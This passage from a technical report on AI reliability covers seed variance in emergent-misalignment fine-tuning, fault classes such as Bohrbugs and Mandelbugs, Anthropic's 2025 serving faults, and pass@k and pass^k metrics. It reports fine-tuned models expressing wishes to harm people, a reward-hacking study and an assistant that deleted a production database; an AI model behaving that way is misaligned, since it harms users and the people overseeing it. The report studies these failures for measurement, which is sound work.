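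Researchers studying emergent misalignment have also begun to repeat their training runs. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, expressed a wish to harm people when answering unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored.

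| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the top two models showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds. The next three showed it on one seed, and the rest on neither. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, because the completions were sampled and a result can fall just short of significance. Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models that showed a significant one. If each seed were equally likely to give the larger effect, the same seed would do so in all five models one time in 16, so this may be luck. The seed may also have fixed something that all the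 models shared, such as the order of the examples.

The seeds also affected when misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B was still aligned at step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, but a developer who chose step 24 based on the first seed would have stopped too late with the second.

Ordinary fine-tuning produces smaller but noticeable differences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset and measured how often they complied with harmful requests at temperature zero. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

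In one case, though, misalignment seems to have come from the recipe rather than from an unlucky run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for different solutions to a narrow fine-tuning task by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was both better aligned on broad questions and fitted the training data about as well, but they searched on only one task.

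### How much two or three runs can show

The formula for failure-free demands also applies to training runs, with each run counted as one demand. If a share r of runs develops a behaviour, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, two clean runs therefore rule out only shares above 78%, three rule out shares above 63%, and ten rule out shares above 26%. To show that fewer than one run in ten develops a behaviour, a developer would need about 30 clean runs.

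Positive results are also hard to interpret with two runs. If 70% of a recipe's runs became misaligned, a pair of runs would both be misaligned 49% of the time, only one would be 42% of the time, and neither would be 9% of the time. The models with mixed results in the table could easily have the same underlying tendency as those with consistent results.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one recipe for reasoning in Greek three times and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For any three runs with normally distributed scores, the 95% interval extends from about half the estimated standard deviation to about six times it. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to confirm their largest improvement, 6.3 points, and about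 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points.

Studies that train only a few seeds usually do so because of cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The reward-hacking study *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) relied mostly on single runs and lists averages over several seeds as still missing.

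### What is unknown about the largest models

Companies generally pretrain each of their largest models once. Repeating the pretraining of even a medium-sized model is expensive. Lovish Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, each from different starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU. The largest current models need far more, and no published study has pretrained one several times to compare the results.

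Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In the jailbreak experiment, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for a billion. These sizes are too close together to show whether the increase would shrink, persist or grow in models a thousand times larger. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so models small enough to train a hundred times may not develop the behaviour at all.

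Later stages of training are cheaper to repeat than pretraining, and researchers have fine-tuned a model with 671 billion weights under two seeds. But these repeats all start from the same pretrained weights, so they would miss most of the variation in which prompts break a model if the jailbreak results hold at larger sizes. Reinforcement learning has also become a large part of training, and outsiders don't know how far two reinforcement learning runs of a leading model would diverge.

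A customer can measure the failure rate of an existing model without knowing this spread, because tests on that model measure its own R(w). The spread matters when a developer wants to predict how the next model will behave, or uses one finished model to claim that a training method is safe. It also matters for red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, much as a change to ordinary software resets the count of failure-free demands.

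## Reproducible and irreproducible failures: Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

A single failure usually doesn't show whether the input, an unlucky sample, the state of a server or the training run was responsible. The easiest test is to repeat the same action. Since the 1980s, software engineers have sorted faults by whether the failure recurs, because a fault that causes the same failure every time needs a different remedy from one that doesn't. They developed the scheme for ordinary programs, which include the software that serves neural networks, and parts of it also apply to the weights.

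### Gray's conjecture and Lindsay's joke

Tandem Computers built machines that kept running when one of their parts broke. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed the failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months from more than 2,000 systems. After he excluded the early failures of new products, software caused about a quarter of the rest, which came to one software failure per system every 50 years. Yet he guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code still contained several thousand faults.

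To explain how so many faults did so little damage, Gray conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are "soft", meaning that the operation usually succeeds if the program returns to a clean state and tries again. He called faults that recur on every retry Bohrbugs, because they are solid like the atom in Niels Bohr's model. Standard tests find them easily, so few remain after months of trials and use. He called the soft faults Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. They depend on rare conditions, such as a full memory or a brief device failure, which have usually changed by the second attempt.

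Gray supported this with one small experiment. He examined the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. The partner also failed in only 1 of 132 cases. Gray also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which about 90% of software faults had a recovery routine, and the routines succeeded 76% of the time. He concluded that the routines cut the failure rate by a factor of four, but the factor is closer to three if the other 10% of faults always caused a failure.

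The spooler result comes from one mature program and includes only the faults that the program detected. If the spooler had printed the wrong page without detecting an error, the log would have no entry for it.

Bruce Lindsay, the IBM database engineer who invented the word Heisenbug, used it more narrowly than Gray. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*, he describes a fault that goes away when somebody tries to look at it. For example, an engineer turns on tracing, which records what the program does, and the program starts to work because tracing has changed the timing or memory layout that the failure depended on. A momentary disk fault is a Heisenbug in Gray's sense because a retry succeeds, but not necessarily in Lindsay's, because tracing may have no effect on it.

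A Mandelbug, named after Benoît Mandelbrot, who studied fractals, is a fault whose behaviour is so complex that its failures look random. Du, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, define a Bohrbug as a fault that people can always reproduce under well-defined conditions. A Mandelbug may not cause the same failure again even under conditions that seem identical. Lindsay's Heisenbugs are a kind of Mandelbug, because a debugging tool changes the conditions in which the program runs.

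### What makes a failure hard to repeat

A fault is a defect in the code. When the program runs the defective part under certain conditions, it enters a wrong internal state, called an error. One error can lead to others, and a failure occurs only when an error affects the program's visible behaviour.

A failure can be hard to repeat because a long time passes between the error and the failure. Suppose a program saves a wrong account number on Monday and uses it on Friday. Somebody who repeats only Friday's steps with a fresh account won't reproduce the failure, because the error happened on Monday.

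The program's surroundings, such as the operating system, other programs and the hardware, can also determine whether a fault has any effect. Suppose two parts of a banking program each add a deposit, one of 50 and one of 20, to a balance of 100. If one part finishes before the other starts, the balance becomes 170. If both read the old balance before either writes a new one, the later write replaces the earlier one, and the balance becomes 150 or 120. The result depends on how the operating system schedules the two parts. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition.

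Du and colleagues also count faults that depend on the timing or order of inputs. They give examples from deep-learning frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build and run neural networks. Baidu's PaddlePaddle returned wrong results when it ran on several GPUs. One fault in Google's TensorFlow appeared on only some runs of the same test code, because the order in which the software copied operations varied.

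These failures, like the variation in model outputs at temperature zero, look random only because engineers can't observe or reproduce the surrounding conditions and earlier events that cause them.

### The Patriot missile system

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile-defence system in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile. The missile hit a US Army barracks, killing 28 reservists and injuring 97.

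The system's computer counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a target would appear next, the software had to convert the count into seconds, which introduced a slight error. The binary form of 0.1 never ends, so a computer that cuts it to 24 binary digits stores a number that is too small by about one ten-millionth. The error grew in proportion to the time since the last reboot. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, such a clock is wrong by a third of a second, during which a missile travelling at 1,700 metres per second covers nearly 600 metres.

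An aging-related bug is a type of Mandelbug that makes a program fail more often the longer it runs, even though the code doesn't change. This usually happens because small errors build up. For example, a program may keep reserving memory without releasing it until none is left.

The Patriot's error was deterministic, so any copy of the system that had run for as long would have made it too. But a tester who rebooted the system before every trial, as the formula for failure-free demands requires, would never have seen it. In such a case the formula supports a claim only about freshly started systems.

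Four days before the attack, the Patriot Project Office warned users that "very long runtimes" could affect targeting. Army officials assumed nobody would run the system long enough to cause a failure, and did not specify how often to reboot it. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Engineers usually deal with a Bohrbug by finding it in testing and removing it. A retry would repeat the conditions that caused the failure, and a second copy of the program would contain the same fault. Removing a Mandelbug is harder, because engineers can't easily isolate a fault when they can't reproduce the failure.

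A retry can succeed after a Mandelbug because the program's environment has changed. The program must restart from a clean state, so some systems save snapshots at regular intervals and return to the latest one after a failure. Tandem's systems combined retries with transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all. If a process failed partway through a transaction, the system undid its incomplete work before a backup process tried again.

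Replication helps for the same reason, if the copies run under different conditions. Gray considered a design in which two processors execute the same instructions in step. The second processor protects against a hardware failure in the first, but any programming fault will make both fail in the same way. A backup that takes over later, with different timing and memory, may avoid a Mandelbug. Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024), in *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, argue that running software in a new or modified environment can often deal with Mandelbug failures. The traditional alternative is to write several independent versions of the program, which is effective but expensive.

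For aging-related bugs, operators can restart the program before it fails, which engineers call software rejuvenation. This only makes sense if the failure rate rises with running time. If the rate is constant, a freshly started program is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has run for a month. Restarting also makes the system unavailable for a while. The Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds to reboot and could not respond to missiles during that time. Rebooting every eight hours would have disabled it for at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the clock error below 0.03 seconds, or about 50 metres of a missile's flight.

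In *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016) studied cases from eleven IT systems in use and built a mathematical model of how such systems recover. The model gives the average time to recovery and the share of time a system is unavailable, so designers can compare recovery strategies.

### How common each class is

If Gray was right, most faults that remain after release should be Mandelbugs. Two older studies, of Tandem's operating system and of open-source applications, together put the share of Mandelbugs between 15% and 80%. Later estimates are mostly in the lower half of that range.

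Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA and Jet Propulsion Laboratory missions. According to Du and colleagues, 36.5% were Mandelbugs. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, estimated the share at 20% to 40% for a product in use.

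Du and colleagues read 3,555 reports that developers of three deep-learning frameworks had labelled as bugs, and judged that 1,552 described actual bugs. The table shows how they classified these bugs, along with figures they quote for other software. The remaining bugs had too little information to classify.

| Software | Bohrbugs | Mandelbugs, including aging-related bugs |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78.2% | 16.4% |
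| PaddlePaddle | 73.1% | 22.6% |
| MXNet | 69.1% | 29.2% |
| Android | 65.2% | 31.4% |
| MySQL (database) | 56.6% | 38% |
| Linux kernel | 55.8% | 36.3% |

The frameworks' low share of Mandelbugs may come partly from the method. Du and colleagues excluded reports with too little information as invalid, including reports of bugs that the developers could not reproduce, which are more likely than others to be Mandelbugs. TensorFlow had 307 invalid reports and 953 actual bugs, 157 of them Mandelbugs. If all 307 invalid reports had described Mandelbugs, the share would have been 37% instead of 16%. The true share must be well below 37%, because some reports were invalid for other reasons, such as a request that nobody followed up.

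Some classifications are also debatable. When MXNet computes the norm of a vector in a 16-bit format, the sum of squares can exceed the format's maximum. Du and colleagues classify this bug as aging-related because they classify all numerical overflows that way, but the same vector would presumably cause an overflow every time.

None of these shares is close to the 131 out of 132 in Gray's experiment. Gray seems to have counted entries in an error log and classified them by whether a retry succeeded, while the later studies classified faults from their descriptions. A Mandelbug that causes a hundred failures adds a hundred entries to a log but counts as one fault in a bug database.

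Gray's reasoning also implies that the share of Mandelbugs should rise as a program matures and users report the Bohrbugs. In Chillarege's product, the share seemed to fall with age. In MXNet and PaddlePaddle it fell over the whole period, and in TensorFlow it rose for two years and then fell. Du and colleagues think that rapid development keeps adding new Bohrbugs, and that developers miss them because they often don't know what the correct output should be.

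### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains them in more detail than the company usually publishes, enough to classify them.

The first fault, in routing, began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a future version that could process much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this time had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

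From the user's point of view this was a Mandelbug, because the quality of an answer depended on the server as well as the prompt. But the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server, so somebody who asked again in the same session would probably have got another degraded answer, as with a Bohrbug. Switching to another provider would have helped, since the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

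The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic doesn't explain why the fault affected some requests and not others. Because it was occasional, it looks like a Mandelbug, but certain prompts could have triggered it every time, with sampling determining whether the bad token appeared. Anthropic removed the setting on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters.

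The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and it began with an earlier problem. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to operations that rounded numbers differently. Some used BF16 and others FP32, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable.

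In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

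This compiler fault was a Heisenbug in Lindsay's sense, since turning on a debugging tool could change its behaviour. It was also a Mandelbug in that it depended on the batch, although its wrong results were much worse than the rounding differences that batches ordinarily cause. The engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that reproduced the fault and sent it to the compiler's developers. Once they knew enough of the conditions, they could treat it much like a Bohrbug. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower. It also withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4, where it had never managed to reproduce the fault.

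The overlapping faults were harder to diagnose because each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random degradation. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two faults on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the failures. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company decided to run evaluations continuously on the live system, where the routing fault would have been visible.

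### A rerun test for learned weights

Engineers devised these classes for faults in code, but Gray sorted his spooler faults without looking at any code, by whether a second attempt failed. A tester can run the same experiment on a neural network by holding the input and weights fixed, running the model many times, and taking the share of runs that fail as an estimate of p(x, w). The failure behaves like one from a Bohrbug if the share is close to 1, and more like one from a Mandelbug if it is clearly between 0 and 1.

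More runs give a more precise estimate of p(x, w). If 3 of 10 runs fail, the 95% interval is roughly 7% to 65%, and if 30 of 100 fail, it is 21% to 40%. With 95% confidence, a tester can conclude that p(x, w) is above 90% after 29 failures in a row, but only that it is below 10% after 29 successes in a row.

Testers usually rerun an input because it has already failed once, and they should leave that first failure out of the count. If an input fails 1% of the time, a tester who sees one failure, reruns the input nine times without another, and reports one failure in ten has overestimated the failure probability by a factor of ten.

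The runs should also cover the conditions of real use. Thirty requests within a minute may all reach the same server, and with sticky routing like Anthropic's, a fault in that server would look like a fault in the weights. If the results are mixed, the tester can repeat the test at temperature zero or with a recorded sampling seed. Any remaining variation must come from the serving system or from something nobody recorded.

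The test can distinguish System A from System B in the report's opening hypothetical example, but a bad copy of System C still looks like System A because the test never changes the weights.

### Faults without a faulty line

One objection to applying the term "Bohrbug" to neural networks is that a network contains no faulty line of code. When a network misreads a sign, nobody can identify the wrong weight. If a Bohrbug is a defect that a programmer can locate, a network can't have one.

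Whether a neural network's failure can be traced to a faulty line of code matters little for the classification, because the classes depend on how a failure comes about. Ordinary software can also fail without a faulty line. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) examines 55 serious software failures in aerospace and attributes 40% of the errors to missing code, for example because nobody had foreseen a situation.

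The objection does weaken the first remedy. A programmer who finds a faulty calculation can correct it and predict what else will change, but retraining a network on a failed example changes many weights at once and may cause new failures elsewhere, so the developer can no longer rely on earlier test results.

Du and colleagues' definition of a Bohrbug also requires a well-defined set of conditions, and for a network these are often unknown. A prompt may fail on every run, but nobody can predict which similar prompts will also fail, since even an innocent rewording can change the result, as Angell and colleagues found.

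### Randomness by design

Another objection is that a language model's randomness is deliberate. A Mandelbug's failures look random because the conditions that cause them are complicated, whereas sampling is simple. When a model gives a wrong answer one time in four, the software has drawn from the model's probabilities as its designers specified.

Engineers can sometimes remove a race condition by controlling the order of operations. Removing sampling, by contrast, makes a language model's mistakes repeatable but does not necessarily correct them. It would therefore be misleading to call every sampled mistake a Mandelbug, even though p(x, w) has the same form in both cases.

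Failures in long tasks are closer to the original idea of a Mandelbug. An agent may misread a file early in a job and produce a broken program hours later, after many steps that depended on the mistake. The delay makes the cause hard to find, as it does in ordinary software. But if somebody has recorded all of the agent's outputs, they can look back through them, which is rarely possible with the internal state of an ordinary program.

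### Retries and unnoticed failures

The strongest objection concerns detection. Gray's method worked because Tandem's processes were "fail-fast", meaning that they checked their inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stopped when they detected an error. Lindsay emphasises that handling a fault always begins with detecting it, usually by means of some redundancy. He points out that a ship's crew with only one clock cannot tell whether it is right.

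A chatbot's wrong answer usually looks like a right one, so no warning triggers a retry, and the user may act on the mistake. Ordinary software can also fail without warning. In NASA's 55 cases, the software was much more likely to produce wrong output than to stop, and rebooting was ineffective at clearing such errors. These were high-impact failures, so they may not represent everyday ones. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) collected 77 reproducible bugs in TensorFlow that affect results without any obvious sign. But Du and colleagues found that more than half of both Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs in the three frameworks caused crashes or error messages, which a program can easily respond to.

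Retries are therefore most useful where something other than the model can check the answer. A coding agent can run a test suite and try again if a test fails, though this only catches mistakes that the tests cover. A spelling checker could have caught the Thai greeting in an English answer, but not a wrong date in a biography.

A retry also needs a clean state, which Tandem's transactions provided by undoing unfinished work. The Replit assistant mentioned at the start of the report had deleted a production database. Rerunning it with a new seed might have produced better behaviour but would not have restored the data. An agent that can only act inside a copy of the system until somebody approves its changes gets much of the protection that transactions gave Tandem's programs.

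### What remains of the scheme

The rerun test still helps a developer choose a remedy. In METR's data, most sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, so for many tasks another attempt by the same agent would have changed nothing. When every run fails, the developer needs a better model, more information in the prompt or a different tool. The boundary between the classes is not sharp, however. An input that fails 99% of the time is irregular in theory, but a user who retries it twice will almost certainly see three failures.

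How much replication helps depends on what the copies share. Two copies of the same weights draw different tokens, so one may succeed when sampling caused the other to fail. On an input with p(x, w) = 1, both fail, like Gray's two processors running in step. A model from another training run may do better, but the benefit is probably limited because Chang and colleagues found that models trained on the same data share many weaknesses.

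Starting a new conversation is a less certain counterpart to restarting a program. A network's weights don't change during ordinary use, so they don't accumulate error over time as the Patriot's clock did. But a conversation accumulates text, including the model's own mistakes, and starting a new one clears that text along with any useful work. By the reasoning for software rejuvenation, this would help only if an agent's failure rate rises as a task goes on, and Zhao could not establish from METR's data whether it does.

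## Counting successes over repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

The rerun test deals with one input at a time. To compare whole systems, researchers repeat every task in a test set several times and average the results over the tasks. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the average probability that all k succeed.

Both follow from the per-input failure probability if the attempts are independent. A task x then fails on all k attempts with probability p(x, w)ᵏ and succeeds on all of them with probability (1 − p(x, w))ᵏ, so

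pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − p(x, w)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of (1 − p(x, w))ᵏ

At k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the system has any chance of solving, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails.

### Agents with the same average score

Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks in a test. A predictable agent with this score solves the same 60% of tasks every time and never solves the others, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task. A mixed agent that always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 20% of the time would average the same score.

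| Agent | pass@1 and pass^1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Mixed | 60% | 91.6% | 50% |

Extra attempts make no difference to the predictable agent. The erratic agent fails eight times in a row with probability 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, and succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

Somebody who knows only the average score might estimate pass^8 by raising 60% to the eighth power. That gives the right answer for the erratic agent but is far too low for the other two. The case k = 2 shows what is missing. Let m be the average success rate and V the variance of the success rates across tasks, which is zero if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Then

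pass^2 = m² + V

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − V

For the predictable agent, V is 0.24, so pass^2 is 0.36 + 0.24 = 60% and pass@2 is 0.84 − 0.24 = 60%. For the erratic agent, V is zero, so pass^2 is 36% and pass@2 is 84%. The correction is more complicated for larger k, but pass^k is always at least mᵏ, because the average of the k-th powers of success rates is at least the k-th power of their average.

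The power mᵏ applies when each attempt is at a newly drawn task. If eight customers each bring a task drawn at random from the test, the chance that the agent completes all eight is m⁸, by the formula for failure-free demands. For the predictable agent, that is only 1.7%. If all eight bring the same randomly chosen task, the chance is pass^8, which is 60% for that agent.

### Estimating both numbers from a limited number of attempts

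Nobody knows p(x, w) exactly, so testers attempt each task n times and count the successes, c. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The tester then averages over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds on three of five attempts and the tester wants to estimate pass^2 and pass@2. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, three contain two successes and nine contain at least one, so the estimates are 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2. Any two attempts chosen in advance both succeed with probability (1 − p(x, w))², so the share of pairs with two successes is an unbiased estimate of pass^2, meaning that it is right on average.

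Calculating pass^k and pass@k directly from the observed success rate overstates pass^k and understates pass@k on average. With an observed rate of 60%, this method gives 0.6² = 36% for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2. The error can be large when there are few attempts. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, its true pass^4 is 6.25%, but a tester who makes four attempts and raises the observed rate to the fourth power will get 16.6% on average.

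The unbiased estimates need at least k attempts per task, so five runs per task are too few to estimate pass^8 this way. With exactly k attempts, each task's estimate is either 0 or 1, which makes it noisy.

### From code generation to customer service

The idea of counting a problem as solved if any of several tries works comes from research on programs that write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs in plain language into C++ code. Their system tried different combinations of translated lines until one passed the public tests, and that program then had to pass hidden tests as well. They called their measure "success rate at B", where B is the maximum number of tries. With a budget of 100 tries, the success rate rose from about 25% to 44.7%. The tries were not independent draws, because the system worked through the combinations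 in order of probability and never repeated one.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited Kulal and colleagues with pass@k and applied it to random samples from OpenAI's Codex, a language model. Codex had to write 164 short Python functions from descriptions, and unit tests checked each one. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, used the unbiased estimate for k up to 100, and showed that the simpler calculation is biased. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

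If each Codex sample had a 28.8% chance of solving any given problem, ten samples would have solved about 97% of the problems. But 100 samples solved only 70.2%, so Codex had almost no chance on many of them. Chen and colleagues give the success rates for three problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For these three, the average success rate is 36%, pass@100 is 80% and pass^8 is 14%, whereas the eighth power of the average is 0.03%.

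The other metric, pass^k, became widely known through τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Sierra, which builds such agents, launched in June 2024. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it while using software tools to look up and change records in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was about 25%, but it would have been 1.9% if each attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success. Its successes were therefore concentrated in tasks that it solved most of the time.

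By 2026 the best models could usually complete the older tasks in a single attempt. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on the retail tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. The page doesn't list pass^8, but pass^8 can't be lower than the eighth power of the average score, so it must be at least 51%, twice GPT-4o's figure. The comparison is rough because Sierra has corrected some tasks since 2024. Speaking to customers is harder than writing to them. According to *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 solved 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents solved 31% to 51% in clean audio conditions.

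*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks set in a bank, where the agent has to find the rules and even its own tools among 698 documents. The researchers made four attempts at each of 97 tasks. GPT-5.2 had the best success rate, 25.5%, when it searched the documents with command-line tools, and Sierra reports a pass^4 of 9.3% at that success rate. With a search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower success rate but a higher pass^4. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives Sierra's results for GPT-5.5 two months later.

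| Test and model | Success rate | Share of tasks solved on every attempt | Success rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-4o (2024), k = 8 | 61% | 25% | 1.9% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 with command-line search, k = 4 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 with search by meaning, k = 4 | 24.7% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
| Banking, GPT-5.5, k = 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

With only 97 tasks in total, these percentages represent small numbers of tasks. GPT-5.2 solved nine tasks on all four attempts with command-line search and 13 with search by meaning, a difference that could easily be luck. With search by meaning, those 13 tasks account for 52 of the model's 96 successes, so the other 44 came from tasks it failed at least once.

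Qwen3.8 Max later led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the banking tasks, with 51.3%. The benchmark reports only the success rate, so pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%. Published scores are also hard to compare because, as Sierra complains on its *τ-Bench leaderboard*, developers rarely disclose the prompts, settings and computing budgets behind them. Sierra asks contributors to submit full recordings of the conversations.

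### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues studied how consistency has changed as models have become more accurate. They ran each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified.

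Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2ŝ − 1)²

where ŝ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An earlier preprint gave a wrong formula, which the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects.

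The measure is closely related to pass@k and pass^k. If we replace ŝ with the true success rates, a little algebra gives

C = 1 − 2 × (pass@2 − pass^2)

The predictable agent scores 1 because its pass@2 and pass^2 are equal. The erratic agent scores 1 − 2 × (0.84 − 0.36) = 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models, even those that often solved the tasks. A broader reliability score, which also covers sensitivity to rewording and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways of solving a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and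 their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

Part of this pattern could come from how consistency is calculated. A model that fails every task is perfectly consistent. If its successor solves half the tasks, but not on every attempt, its consistency falls even though it is more useful. At high accuracy the effect reverses, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time on average can't have a true consistency below (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. This measure is therefore only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

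Five runs per task also make models look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but it will score 0.2 on average because some tasks will split five to zero or four to one by luck.

The researchers set the temperature to zero to remove sampling, except for reasoning models, which had no such setting and kept their providers' default sampling. The older models' answers could vary between attempts only because of the servers or the simulated customer, while the reasoning models' answers could also vary because of sampling. This may have made the newer models look less consistent than they would in a fair comparison, though reasoning models were still generally more reliable than their non-reasoning counterparts. The study also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and a different program around the same model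 might produce a different pattern.

An agent can also be highly consistent because it fails the same tasks every time. The project's public results page, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists 13 agents. One with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, higher than the 0.65 of an agent with 80.8% accuracy. All 13 consistency scores are whole multiples of 1/26, which the corrected formula would rarely produce, so they probably come from the old one and give the share of the 26 tasks on which all five attempts agreed. If so, the weaker agent got the same result on all five attempts for 18 tasks. With an accuracy of 32.1%, it can have solved at most eight of them every time, so it must have failed at least ten on every attempt.

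A customer would not want that agent, but its failures are easier to plan for than an erratic agent's. A company could find the ten tasks in testing and assign them to a person.

### One success or no failures

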